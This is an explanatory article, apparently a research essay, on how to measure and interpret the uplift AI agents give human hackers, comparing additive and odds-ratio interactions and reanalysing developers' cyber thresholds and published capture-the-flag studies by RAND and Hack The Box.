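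### Did some successes need both?

A team can beat every benchmark without it being clear which of its successes needed both partners. Success rates sometimes show that at least a certain share did. The argument is easiest to follow in the four-cell example, where the two factors are expertise and the agent.

Each attempt can be treated as having a fixed outcome, luck included, under each of the four conditions. One attempt might succeed only if the operator is an expert, while another might succeed with either expertise or the agent. The 16 possible patterns of success and failure are called response types. VanderWeele and Knol say that a "sufficient cause interaction" is present if some cases have the outcome with both factors but not with either one alone, which means at least one sufficient cause must include both factors. For example, an agent and an unpatched server might be enough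 for one intrusion, while another might require an agent, an expert and an unusual configuration.

In the four-cell example, 50% of attempts succeed with both factors. At most 20% of attempts can be ones that would also succeed with expertise alone, and at most 25% can be ones that would also succeed with the agent alone. Even if these two groups don't overlap, they cover only 45% of attempts. At least 5% must therefore succeed with both factors and fail with only one:

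share that needs both ≥ p11 − p10 − p01.

VanderWeele and Knol credit VanderWeele and Robins (2007) with showing that a positive value implies that such cases exist.

The minimum is higher if neither factor ever turns a success into a failure, an assumption called monotonicity. The 5% of attempts that succeed with neither factor would then also succeed with expertise alone and with the agent alone, so adding 20% and 25% counts them twice. Attempts that would succeed with at least one factor alone therefore make up at most 40%, and at least 10% of attempts need both factors. This 10% minimum equals the full additive interaction, p11 − p10 − p01 + p00.

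Under monotonicity only six response types remain, and the four success rates still don't determine how common each one is. These two distributions both fit the example:

| Response type | Fewest that need both | Most that need both |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 5% | 5% |
| Succeeds only with expertise | 15% | 0% |
| Succeeds only with the agent | 20% | 5% |
| Succeeds with either | 0% | 15% |
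| Succeeds only with both | 10% | 25% |
| Never succeeds | 50% | 50% |

Between 10% and 25% of attempts succeed only with both an expert and the agent, even though the odds-ratio interaction is 0.63, which is below 1. Both results can hold because multiplying the odds ratios already predicts many such attempts. If experts with the agent had succeeded at the 61.3% rate that this rule predicts, at least 16.3% of attempts would have needed both, or at least 21.3% under monotonicity. An odds-ratio interaction below 1 therefore doesn't rule out attempts that need both the expert and the agent.

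A stricter test is whether some attempts succeed with both factors and fail in all three other conditions. Without assuming monotonicity, passing this test requires p11 − p10 − p01 − p00 to be positive, and in the four-cell example it is exactly zero. The equivalent test for risk ratios requires a RERI above 2, and the example's RERI is exactly 2. VanderWeele and Knol describe a study of diarrhoea that passes. Compared with people who had neither infection, the risk was 2.63 times as high with rotavirus alone, 1.13 times with the parasite *Giardia* alone and 10.72 times with both, which gives a RERI of 7.96 (confidence interval 3.13 to 18.92).

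### When the assumptions fail

VanderWeele and Knol say that data can't verify monotonicity, so researchers have to justify it from knowledge of the subject. They find it plausible that smoking never prevents lung cancer, but they note that alcohol may cause strokes in some people and prevent them in others.

Human supervision makes monotonicity doubtful in hacking. A novice might leave the agent alone and let it succeed, while an expert might stop it midway through an unfamiliar but effective attack. Experts may also spend too long checking each command, or send the agent after a weakness that isn't there. In the hotel-review experiment, where human involvement lowered accuracy, the AI alone must have been right and the combination wrong on at least 4% of the reviews. Even an average improvement wouldn't rule out such harm, because larger gains elsewhere could offset it. Without a good argument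 for monotonicity, the safer minimum for the four-cell example is 5%.

The 5% is also correct only if nothing else explains the differences between the groups, which is uncertain because researchers can't randomly assign expertise. The three-condition design has an advantage because they can randomly assign each target to a human, an agent or a team.

An attempt can need both expertise and the agent even if the expert and the agent don't work together. In the earlier invented attack, they worked on separate, independent steps. Expertise raised the chance of completing the first step from 50% to 80%, and the agent raised the chance of completing the second from 40% to 90%. If neither ever causes a step to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, 30% of attempts need expertise for the first step and 50% need the agent for the second, so 15% need both, which equals the additive interaction.

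In the three-condition trial with rates of 20%, 30% and 45%, the minimum is 45 − 20 − 30 = −5%. Monotonicity doesn't raise it, because p00 is zero. A negative minimum is not evidence that the partners didn't need each other. If neither partner harms the other's attempt, the share of attempts that needed both could be from 0% to 15%. It would be 0% if the team failed to use some of the partners' separate strengths and achieved nothing new, or if the partners' separate successes overlapped just enough to account for all 45%.

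Monotonicity rules out the first explanation, so a share of 0% would require both partners to succeed separately on the same 5% of attempts. The share would be 15% if the agent would have succeeded on every attempt where the human did.

The test can't give a positive result when the human's and the agent's separate success rates add up to 100% or more. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the human 20%, the minimum is zero at best, even if the team never fails. Hard targets are more informative. If neither partner ever succeeds alone and the team succeeds in 10% of attempts, all of those successes needed both partners. The 2024 meta-analysis excluded tasks that a human or an AI can do only with the other's help, so its negative average doesn't cover the cases where a partnership matters most.

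## Which scale fits a decision about AI risk thresholds?

The harm that hackers cause depends on how often they attack and how much damage each intrusion does, as well as on how often they succeed. A simple model multiplies four terms:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success probability × damage per success.

If an agent changes only the probability that an attack succeeds, the harm it adds is proportional to the risk difference. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and each success does $10,000 of damage. One extra percentage point of success then adds 10 intrusions and $100,000 of damage a year, whether the rate rises from 5% to 6% or from 50% to 51%. The odds ratio, however, is 1.21 for the first change and 1.04 for the second.

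In the four-cell example, the agent adds 30 successes per 100 attempts for experts and 20 for novices, but novices may attack far more often. If novices make 10,000 attempts a year and experts make 500, the agent adds 2,000 intrusions by novices and 150 by experts. Experts would then account for most of the added harm only if an expert's intrusion did more than 13 times as much damage as a novice's. That could well happen if experts attack banks while novices attack small websites.

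The agent may also change the other terms. In this invented case, it makes attacking so much easier that people make four times as many attempts:

| | Attempts | Success rate | Intrusions | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $0.5 million |
| Only the success rate rises | 1,000 | 25% | 250 | $2.5 million |
| Only the number of attempts rises | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | $2 million |
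| Both rise | 4,000 | 25% | 1,000 | $10 million |

The two changes add $2 million and $1.5 million separately, but $9.5 million together. A trial that gives every operator the same number of attempts would detect only the change in the success rate.

The formula also assumes that each success does further damage. It suits thefts from thousands of firms better than sabotage of one power station, where further attempts add little damage once one has succeeded.

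### What do the developers' thresholds measure?

Many AI developers set capability thresholds for their models. Reaching a threshold triggers additional scrutiny or safeguards, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists nine companies whose policies have such thresholds. According to the comparison, xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

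OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets three tiers for cyber offence. A Tier 1 model gives help "equivalent to publicly available resources" or material technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. A Tier 3 model with tools can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a high-level goal.

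Tier 3 is about absolute capability. Tier 2 mixes uplift with absolute capability, since its definition mentions uplift but its examples are of what the model can automate. It also has no stated baseline for the uplift. OpenAI's equivalent tier for biological and chemical weapons has one, comparing novices' access to the model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI rated this specialised hacking model Critical and had rated its predecessor High. OpenAI also said that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla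 classified as high severity. This is impressive evidence of what experts can do with the model, but it doesn't measure the model's uplift, which depends on how many flaws the same researchers would have found without it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a baseline without generative AI. This threshold is closer to the expected-harm formula than OpenAI's tiers are. Additional harm is a difference between two amounts, so the wording implies an additive scale, although Google doesn't name a scale or say how much harm is too much.

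Google uses a different comparison when it decides whether to release a model that has reached the threshold. It considers what other public models can already do, because a release adds less risk if attackers have access to a similar model. In the four-cell example, the agent raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points compared with no AI. If another public agent already gave them a 22% success rate, releasing the new one would add only 3 points.

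Anthropic (2023) included thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's public revision log, up to version 3.3 of May 2026, discusses thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for hacking. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says includes a "tiered system for evaluating model capabilities". This suggests that the tiers measure absolute capability, but they could depend on either what the model can do alone or how much it helps an attacker.

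| Threshold | What it concerns | Compared with | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Uplift and absolute capability | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Absolute capability | No comparison needed | Not stated |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Added expected harm | No generative AI | Additive by implication |

These thresholds also concern much more serious events than capturing a flag. OpenAI defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. Relating a trial to that definition requires an estimate of how often an intrusion leads to harm on that scale. If one intrusion in 100,000 did, the 2,150 extra intrusions a year in the four-cell example would add about 0.02 severe incidents a year, or one every 47 years. The one-in-100,000 rate is invented, and a trial of flag capture provides almost no evidence about the real rate.

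### Why a threshold needs success rates more than an interaction

A threshold about autonomous attacks requires only one success rate, the agent's own. A threshold about uplift requires attackers' success rates with and without the agent. A threshold about added harm requires both rates for each group of attackers, as well as how many attempts each group makes and how much damage it does. None of these calculations requires the interaction as a separate input.

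Two trials can even have the same additive interaction and very different consequences. The last column of this table assumes 10,000 novice attempts and 500 expert attempts a year, as before:

| | Novice | Expert | Novice with agent | Expert with agent | Additive interaction | Odds-ratio interaction | Extra intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell example | 5% | 20% | 25% | 50% | +10 points | 0.63 | 2,150 |
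| Another invented trial | 1% | 2% | 2% | 13% | +10 points | 3.6 | 155 |

The second trial has the same synergy as the first on the additive scale and much more on the odds-ratio scale, but its agent adds only about a fourteenth as many intrusions. A developer who ranked the two agents by synergy would restrict the one that adds fewer intrusions.

Uncertainty about the success rates matters too. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Under such a rule, the decision may depend on the upper end of the confidence interval. If experts with the agent succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts, the best estimate of their success rate would be 50%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 65%. A developer with a 60% threshold could not rule out that the agent had reached it.

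The additive interaction is useful for working out what is responsible for the harm. Suppose experts make 500 attempts with the agent and succeed in 250. At the novices' 5% success rate without the agent, they would have succeeded in 25. Expertise alone accounts for another 75, the agent alone for 100, and the interaction for the remaining 50. Withholding the agent would prevent 150 intrusions, while replacing the experts with novices who have the agent would prevent 125. Adding those two figures would count the 50 twice, just as adding the benefits of separate smoking and asbestos programmes would count some prevented cases twice.

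The interaction also matters when a trial leaves out one of the groups. If researchers tested the agent only on novices but knew that experts succeed 20% of the time without it, they would need an assumption about the interaction to predict how experts would do with it. They would predict 100 extra intrusions in 500 expert attempts if they assumed no additive interaction, and about 206 if they assumed no odds-ratio interaction. The true figure in the example is 150, so the first prediction is 50 too low and the second about 56 too high.

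### How quantitative risk models combine the terms

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that capability thresholds don't measure risk, so nobody can use them to tell how much a safeguard reduces it. They instead estimate expected annual economic damage, using the same four terms as the formula above. Their nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

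The models take the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. It has 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. In the models, each tactic either succeeds or fails, and an attack succeeds only if all the relevant tactics do. For example, an attack that needs three tactics with success probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25% has a 10% chance of succeeding.

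Some tactics can involve several techniques, which the models combine in three ways. Suppose two techniques would work 30% and 50% of the time, independently of each other:

| Rule | When it applies | Chance that the tactic succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both | 15% |
| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 65% |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 30% or 50%, depending on the choice |

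Murray and colleagues first estimate each term assuming AI gives attackers negligible help. They then ask how each term would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts provided estimates at larger scale. A computer simulation repeatedly draws values from the resulting ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

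With the AI systems available at the time, the risk models showed added risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more from AI. All four terms contributed to the increase, which is a reason not to judge an agent by success rates alone. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. A trial can improve estimates of success probabilities, but it can do little to improve estimates of those quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

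Where attempts end and success begins is partly a choice about how to count. The models sometimes treat reconnaissance (finding out about the target) as always successful, and count failures at this stage as fewer attempts. Suppose 1,000 people set out to attack, half of them get past reconnaissance, and 20% of those succeed. An agent then gets everyone past reconnaissance and changes nothing else. If every would-be attacker counts as an attempt, the success rate rises from 10% to 20%. If only those who get past reconnaissance count, it stays at 20% while attempts double. There are 100 extra intrusions either way, but the risk difference is 10 percentage points under the first count and zero under the second.

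AI may also lead attackers to choose different targets. Murray and colleagues call this "target uplift" and study it by pairing scenarios with small and large victims. A change in targets can raise harm even as the success rate falls. For example, if 25 of 100 attacks on small firms succeed and each success costs the victim $10,000, the damage is $250,000. If the attackers switch to large firms and only 5 of 100 attacks succeed, but each success costs the victim $1 million, the damage is $5 million.

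### What multiplying separate gains assumes

The gains from expertise and the agent don't necessarily multiply just because the steps do. The risk-ratio rule assumes that they multiply. In the four-cell example, it uses a factor of 4 for expertise and 5 for the agent, and it predicts that experts with the agent always succeed.

This calculation would be correct if expertise and the agent helped with separate, independent steps, but only one set of steps fits the numbers. A step that expertise makes four times as likely must start at 25% or less, and a step that the agent makes five times as likely must start at 20% or less. For novices to succeed 5% of the time overall, the two steps must start at exactly 25% and 20%, with every other step already certain. Expertise then raises the first step to 100%, and the agent does the same for the second.

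Experts with the agent succeed only half the time, so the gains from expertise and from the agent must not simply multiply. Perhaps both help with the same step. An expert who already knows how to find a weakness gains little from an agent that finds it too. Or some other step may cause half of all attempts to fail, however skilled the operator is. In either case, a risk model that multiplies separately measured gains would overestimate the harm from experts with the agent, so modelers need evidence about which steps expertise and the agent each affect.

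The same caution applies to the four terms of the expected-harm formula. Multiplying them is correct if they all describe the same situation, but the gains in each term may not. If an agent attracts many new attackers who are less skilled than the existing ones, the average success rate will rise by less than it did in a trial with the existing attackers.

### Carrying a result to a harder target

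A trial uses a few test networks, while a release decision concerns every network that attackers might try. Many of these will be better defended than the test networks, and ratios may carry over to them more accurately than risk differences do.

Suppose researchers want to use the novices' results, 5% without the agent and 25% with it, to forecast its effect on a network where novices alone succeed 1% of the time. The forecast depends on which measure they hold constant:

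| Measure held constant | Forecast with the agent | Extra intrusions in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference of 20 points | 21% | 2,000 |
| Risk ratio of 5 | 5% | 400 |
| Odds ratio of 6.33 | 6.0% | about 500 |

The forecast from the risk difference looks implausible because the agent adds as many percentage points as before, even though better defences have cut the success of novices working alone by four fifths. In the forecasts from the two ratios, the defences also limit what the agent can add. These two forecasts are similar here because success is fairly rare.

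The odds ratio and risk ratio diverge on easier networks. If novices alone succeed 40% of the time, a constant risk difference predicts 60% success with AI, a constant odds ratio predicts 81%, and a constant risk ratio predicts an impossible 200%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they apply a treatment effect to patients with a different baseline risk, and they disagree about which measure is most stable. One argument for the odds ratio is that holding it constant never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1, though the prediction can still be wrong. In the reviews of medical meta-analyses, ratios varied less than risk differences, but the reviews give no reason to prefer odds ratios to risk ratios.

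Odds ratios also change when researchers combine different kinds of target, even if the agent's odds ratio is the same on each kind, a property statisticians call non-collapsibility. Suppose half the targets are hard, with a 5% success rate for novices, and half are easy, with a 50% rate. An odds ratio of 6.33 raises these rates to 25% and 86.4%. Overall success rises from 27.5% to 55.7%, which is an odds ratio of 3.3. Anyone who applied that overall figure to the hard targets alone would forecast 15% when the true rate is 25%. Risk differences are collapsible. The agent adds 20 percentage points on hard targets and 36.4 on easy ones, and the overall gain of 28.2 is their average.

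*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) helps explain when each measure should stay constant. It splits an effect into the chance of causing an outcome that would not otherwise have occurred and the chance of preventing one that would have. For an agent, these are the share of failures it turns into successes and the share of successes it turns into failures. If the agent turns no successes into failures, and turns the same share of failures into successes in every group, the ratio of failure rates stays constant. In the four-cell example, the agent turns about 21% of novices' failures into successes, and applying the same share to experts gives the independence benchmark of 36.8%.

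That assumption may be reasonable when the operator changes but the target doesn't. It is much less reasonable for a better-defended network. If novices alone succeed 1% of the time there, it predicts that novices with the agent would succeed 21.8% of the time. The agent would still turn 21% of failures into successes, as if the better defences had no effect on it.

Under the same formulas, risk ratios are better suited to safeguards. If a safeguard only prevents intrusions and always stops 60% of those that would have succeeded, it cuts a success rate of 5% to 2% and one of 50% to 20%. The risk ratio is 0.4 in both cases, but the reduction is 3 percentage points in the first and 30 in the second. The measure that suits the agent's effect may therefore not suit the safeguard's.

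For harder targets, the right measure depends on what makes them harder. In each row of this invented table, novices alone succeed 1% of the time, down from 5% in the trial:

| What makes the new network harder | Novices with agent | Measure that stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| The latent-score model holds and only the difficulty rises | 6.0% | Odds ratio |
| An extra, independent step that 20% pass, with or without the agent | 5% | Risk ratio |
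| An extra, independent step that 20% pass alone and 80% pass with the agent | 20% | None |

The second row could describe a network with a security team that operators must evade, if the agent doesn't help with evasion. The third could describe one where the agent is especially good at getting past the new defence. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra improved at exploitation but hardly at evasion. Those tests compared two AI models, not people with and without an agent, so they can't show which row is closest for human operators.

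The best argument for ratios is practical, because a constant ratio is often a better starting assumption than a constant risk difference when targets become harder. But there is no general reason to expect any measure to stay constant. Researchers can check whether one does by running the trial on several networks of different difficulty and using the results from some to predict the others.

### Using an odds ratio to estimate added harm

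A developer can estimate the agent's effect on one scale and make the decision on another. Suppose trials on several networks suggest that the odds ratio for novices is fairly stable at 6.33, and that novices working alone break into 1% of the targets that matter. The agent then raises the odds of success from 0.0101 to 0.0640, and the success rate from 1% to 6.0%, a gain of 5.0 percentage points. With 10,000 attempts a year and $20,000 of damage per success, the agent would add about $10 million of harm a year.

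If the developer had decided not to release an agent that adds more than $15 million a year, this one would pass. It would also pass with a constant risk ratio, which gives $8 million, but fail with a constant risk difference, which gives $40 million. All three figures are on the additive scale, so they differ in how the success rate is forecast, not in how the extra intrusions are valued.

The developer should also convert the whole range of plausible odds ratios, not just the middle one. Suppose the true odds ratio is equally likely to be 3 or 13.4, which average 6.33 on the log scale. The success rates are then 2.9% and 11.9%, which average 7.4%, and the expected added harm is about $12.8 million. The middle estimate gave only $10 million because, at low success rates, multiplying the odds ratio by some factor adds more percentage points than dividing it by the same factor removes. Calculating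 harm for each possible value and then averaging, as Murray and colleagues do by simulation, avoids this error. The developer can repeat the calculation for experts, using the experts' baseline, number of attempts and damage, and add the two totals.

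## What do published hacking studies show on each scale?

Published hacking studies seldom give all four success rates of a two-by-two trial, so readers can often calculate the interaction on one scale but not the other. Four sets of results are complete enough to be useful. Two are from RAND. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, people used chatbots, and in the retest by Sperisen and colleagues, an agent attempted the same challenges. The third set comes from the NeuroGrid contest, described in Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, and the fourth comes from a university contest run by Tang and colleagues.

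| Study | What it compares | What is missing | Scale its authors use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices and technical people, with and without chatbots | Professional attackers, agents | Percentage points, and ratios for speed |
| Sperisen and colleagues | An agent with very little supervision | Human participants using the agent | Solved or not, with time and cost |
| Hack The Box | Teams with and without agents, on tasks of four difficulties | Random assignment, skill measured beforehand | Ratios of solve rates |
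| Tang and colleagues | People offered an AI assistant, and agents alone | A group without AI | Success rates and percentage points |

### RAND's trial with chatbots

Of the four studies, only RAND's randomly assigned AI access to people. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The AI group used leading models of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges involved network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

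The estimated uplift in completing a whole attack chain was generally not statistically significant in either skill tier. On the easiest of the three chains, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. The additive interaction is therefore 5 − 18 = −13 points. Aguirre and colleagues say this may indicate "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers more, but they call the evidence limited.

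If each of the four cells held a quarter of the 157 participants, or about 39 people, the 95% confidence interval around −13 would extend roughly 25 points in each direction, from −38 to +12. The trial is therefore compatible with a large levelling effect, with no levelling effect, and with technical people gaining somewhat more than others.

RAND's summary gives the two gains but not the success rates behind them, and the odds-ratio interaction depends on those rates. Two invented sets of rates, both with gains of 18 and 5 points, give opposite signs:

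| | Novices | Technical participants | Novices' odds ratio | Technical participants' odds ratio | Odds-ratio interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 5% to 23% | 60% to 65% | 5.7 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| Second set | 40% to 58% | 93% to 98% | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

The two possibilities are not equally likely. An 18-point gain has its smallest odds ratio, 2.07, when it runs from 41% to 59%. For the odds-ratio interaction to be positive, the technical participants' 5-point gain would need a larger odds ratio than the novices' 18-point gain, which is possible only if the technical participants started above about 90% or below about 5%. The low start would also require novices to have done better without AI than technical participants did, because from an equal or lower start, an 18-point gain would multiply the novices' odds by more than a 5-point gain multiplied the technical participants'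 odds.

That leaves a starting rate above 90%. Sperisen and colleagues write that participants in the first study "generally struggled even with AI assistance", so such a high rate is hard to believe, even on the easiest chain. If the reported gains are simple differences between groups, the best guess is that the interaction was negative on both scales.

The choice of scale also affects how to interpret RAND's finding that novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, instead of helping equally with every task. But if they measured uplift in percentage points, a constant odds ratio could produce the same pattern. If AI doubled the odds of success on every question, it would raise the success rate on an early question from 50% to 67%,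 a gain of 17 points, and on a late one from 5% to 9.5%, a gain of less than 5. The onboarding explanation may still be right, but distinguishing it from a constant odds ratio would require success rates for each question.

RAND measured speed with ratios. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures cover only people who finished, so randomisation doesn't make the groups with and without AI comparable. If AI helped some weaker novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, the AI group would contain more slow finishers, and the 2.2 figure would understate how much time AI saved a given novice.

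The trial also tested models with their safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Refusals may affect the two skill tiers differently. In the university contest, Tang and colleagues found 91% of guardrail errors in the chat logs of people with little experience using AI for security problems. One participant triggered a refusal by bluntly asking for a target's social security number. If RAND's novices were also worse at phrasing requests, a model without safeguards would have helped them more, and the additive interaction would have been further below zero.

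### The same challenges with an agent

The retest used Claude Code with two newer Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and the human's only job was to deal with frozen processes. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20.

This makes the two cells with AI out of date as estimates of what attackers can now do, but the two without AI are still a useful baseline. The next table shows what the retest would imply if anybody who ran the agent did as well as RAND's researchers. The rates without AI on the easiest chain come from the first invented set above, and "about 0%" represents RAND's finding that nearly everybody failed the harder chains.

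| | Novice | Technical | Novice with AI | Technical with AI | Additive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest chain, chatbots | 5% | 60% | 23% | 65% | −13 points |
| Easiest chain, agent | 5% | 60% | 100% | 100% | −55 points |
| Harder chains, chatbots | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0 |
| Harder chains, agent | about 0% | about 0% | 100% | 100% | about 0 |

On the harder chains, the additive interaction stays at about zero while the uplift rises from almost nothing to almost 100 percentage points in both groups. The additive interaction alone therefore doesn't show the most important change between the two studies. The odds-ratio interaction can't show it either, because the odds of success are infinite at 100%.

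The retest is weaker evidence than a trial in one respect, because no novices took part. Sperisen and colleagues infer that people without expertise could now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code, though they concede that some non-technical users may find the installation daunting. The inference seems reasonable given how little the researchers did, but a novice might interrupt the agent or misread its output.

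The runs weren't all independent either. One model used progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. In a trial, this would inflate the later operator's success rate, so experimenters should restore every target to its original state between attempts.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation and that future evaluations probably need active defenders. Later results support the point about saturation. Zorz reports that two models broke into a hardened network without an operator.

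### Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest

NeuroGrid took place in November 2025. It is less useful than RAND's trial for measuring what AI causes, because teams chose for themselves whether to enter with an agent, but its report gives success rates for both kinds of team. The gains and ratios in this table are calculated from those rates:

| Outcome | Human-only teams | Teams with agents | Gain | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
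|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one task | 46.0% | 72.5% | 26.5 points | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Average very easy task | 19.1% | 42.6% | 23.5 points | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Average easy task | 5.9% | 20.1% | 14.2 points | 3.4 | 4.0 |

(The report prints 73.3% in the first row, but 87 of 120 teams is 72.5%.)

From very easy to easy tasks, the gain from AI use shrinks by 9.3 points, while the odds ratio grows from 3.1 to 4.0. The interaction between AI use and task difficulty therefore has opposite signs on the two scales.

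The comparison has the same structure as the four-cell example, with a very easy task in place of an expert operator. The four rates are 5.9%, 19.1%, 20.1% and 42.6%, close to the example's invented 5%, 20%, 25% and 50%. The additive interaction is +9.3 points and the odds-ratio interaction is 0.78, so the two scales disagree, as they do in the example. With only 120 AI teams, neither direction is certain. If each rate came from one attempt per team, the 95% intervals would be roughly −2 to +21 points and 0.4 to 1.5. Averaging over several tasks narrows these intervals somewhat, and how much depends on how similar a team's results are across tasks.

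### Does the AI advantage peak at medium difficulty?

Hack The Box reports, as one of its main findings, that the AI advantage is largest on medium tasks, with ratios of 2.40 for very easy tasks, 3.89 for medium ones and 2.97 for hard ones. It advises companies to give AI tools to mid-career analysts first because they work at the medium level.

In percentage points, the AI teams' advantage almost certainly doesn't peak on medium tasks. The text gives no solve rates for medium and hard tasks, but human-only teams solved 5.9% of easy tasks and presumably no more than that of medium ones. If the AI teams' rate on medium tasks was 3.89 times as high, their gain was at most 2.89 × 5.9 = 17 points, less than the 23.5 points on very easy tasks. For the gain to exceed 23.5 points, human-only teams would have had to solve more than 8% of medium tasks, a higher rate than on easy ones.

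Measured by odds ratios, the gain from AI is largest on medium tasks unless human-only teams solved fewer than about 1% of them. The risk ratio of 3.89 for medium tasks corresponds to an odds ratio of 4.0 if human-only teams solved 1% of them and 4.8 if they solved 5.9%. The odds ratio for easy tasks is 4.0. For a company that wants the most extra tasks solved per attempt, the percentage-point gain is the more useful measure, and it is largest on the easiest tasks.

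These checks are approximate because Hack The Box divides the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate on each challenge and then averages the ratios. It says this stops challenges that many teams attempted from dominating, but the method can give a lot of weight to challenges that almost nobody solved. For example, suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human-only teams solve one challenge, while 5% and 0.5% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 10, which average 6, although the AI teams' average solve rate (22.5%) is only 2.2 times the human-only teams' (10.25%). On NeuroGrid's very easy tasks, the two methods give closer results, 2.40 and 2.23.

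The fall on hard tasks is also less informative than it looks, because there were eight times as many human-only teams as AI teams. The report treats the three challenges that no AI team solved as signs of a limit to what AI can do. But if one of the 958 human-only teams solved a challenge and AI teams were three times as likely to solve it, there would still be about a 69% chance that none of the 120 AI teams did. The imbalance also affects the comparison of the best teams, since a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional team. A human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the top AI team solved 32.

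### Does the advantage shrink among better teams?

The report's other main finding is that the AI advantage falls with skill, from 3.2 times among all active teams to 2.84 in the top 25%, 2.3 in the top 10% and 1.69 in the top 5%. This looks like the interaction between expertise and AI that a two-by-two trial would measure.

Checking it on other scales requires absolute rates. The report gives one overall pair, 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams. Its opening page applies the resulting 70% improvement to teams that completed at least one challenge, while IT Brief New Zealand, a trade publication, describes the same pair as the solve rates of top teams. The report's description is more plausible, because 16% of 36 challenges is fewer than six. That seems too low for the top 5% of human-only teams (48 teams) when about 183 human-only teams solved the average very easy task.

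If the pair of rates covers only teams with at least one solve, including the teams that solved nothing gives about 19.6% and 7.4% for all active teams. The gain is then 12 percentage points, the risk ratio 2.7 and the odds ratio 3.1. The risk ratio is below the headline 3.2, probably because of the averaging method.

How the top 5% compare depends on the human-only teams' solve rate in that tier:

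| Top human-only teams (assumed) | Top AI teams, at 1.69 times | Gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.8% | 13.8 points | 2.0 |
| 30% | 50.7% | 20.7 points | 2.4 |
| 50% | 84.5% | 34.5 points | 5.5 |

The top teams' gain exceeds 12 points if the top human-only teams solved more than about 18% of challenges. They almost certainly did, since human-only teams that solved at least one challenge averaged 16%. So although the headline advantage shrinks with skill, it probably grows when measured in percentage points. It also grows as an odds ratio if the top human-only teams solved more than about 39%. These cut-offs are approximate because they rely on averaged ratios, but only a large error would make it true that top teams gain less on every scale.

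Treating these tiers as levels of expertise has a more basic problem. Hack The Box sorted teams by their final ranking, which depends on how many challenges they solved, so it selected teams using the outcome it then compared. If it used one cut-off for all teams, AI and human-only teams above it would have similar scores partly because of the selection. If the cut-off was the top 5% within each group, the comparison is between about 6 AI teams and 48 human-only teams. The report calls the top 5% "elite" and links the top 25% to mid-career staff, but a junior team that did unusually well in this one contest would also count as elite. Measuring skill before the contest would avoid sorting teams by their results.

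Strong teams may also be more likely to use AI. In the 2026 contest, 68% of the top 25 teams had an agent, compared with 21% of the next 75, according to figures in Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. If the teams that brought agents to NeuroGrid were already stronger, all of the AI advantages measured there are overstated, and nobody can tell from the solve rates by how much.

Hack The Box also sells training for both people and AI agents, and its report recommends that companies invest in such training. That is a reason to check its claims carefully, and the company published enough numbers to check some of them.

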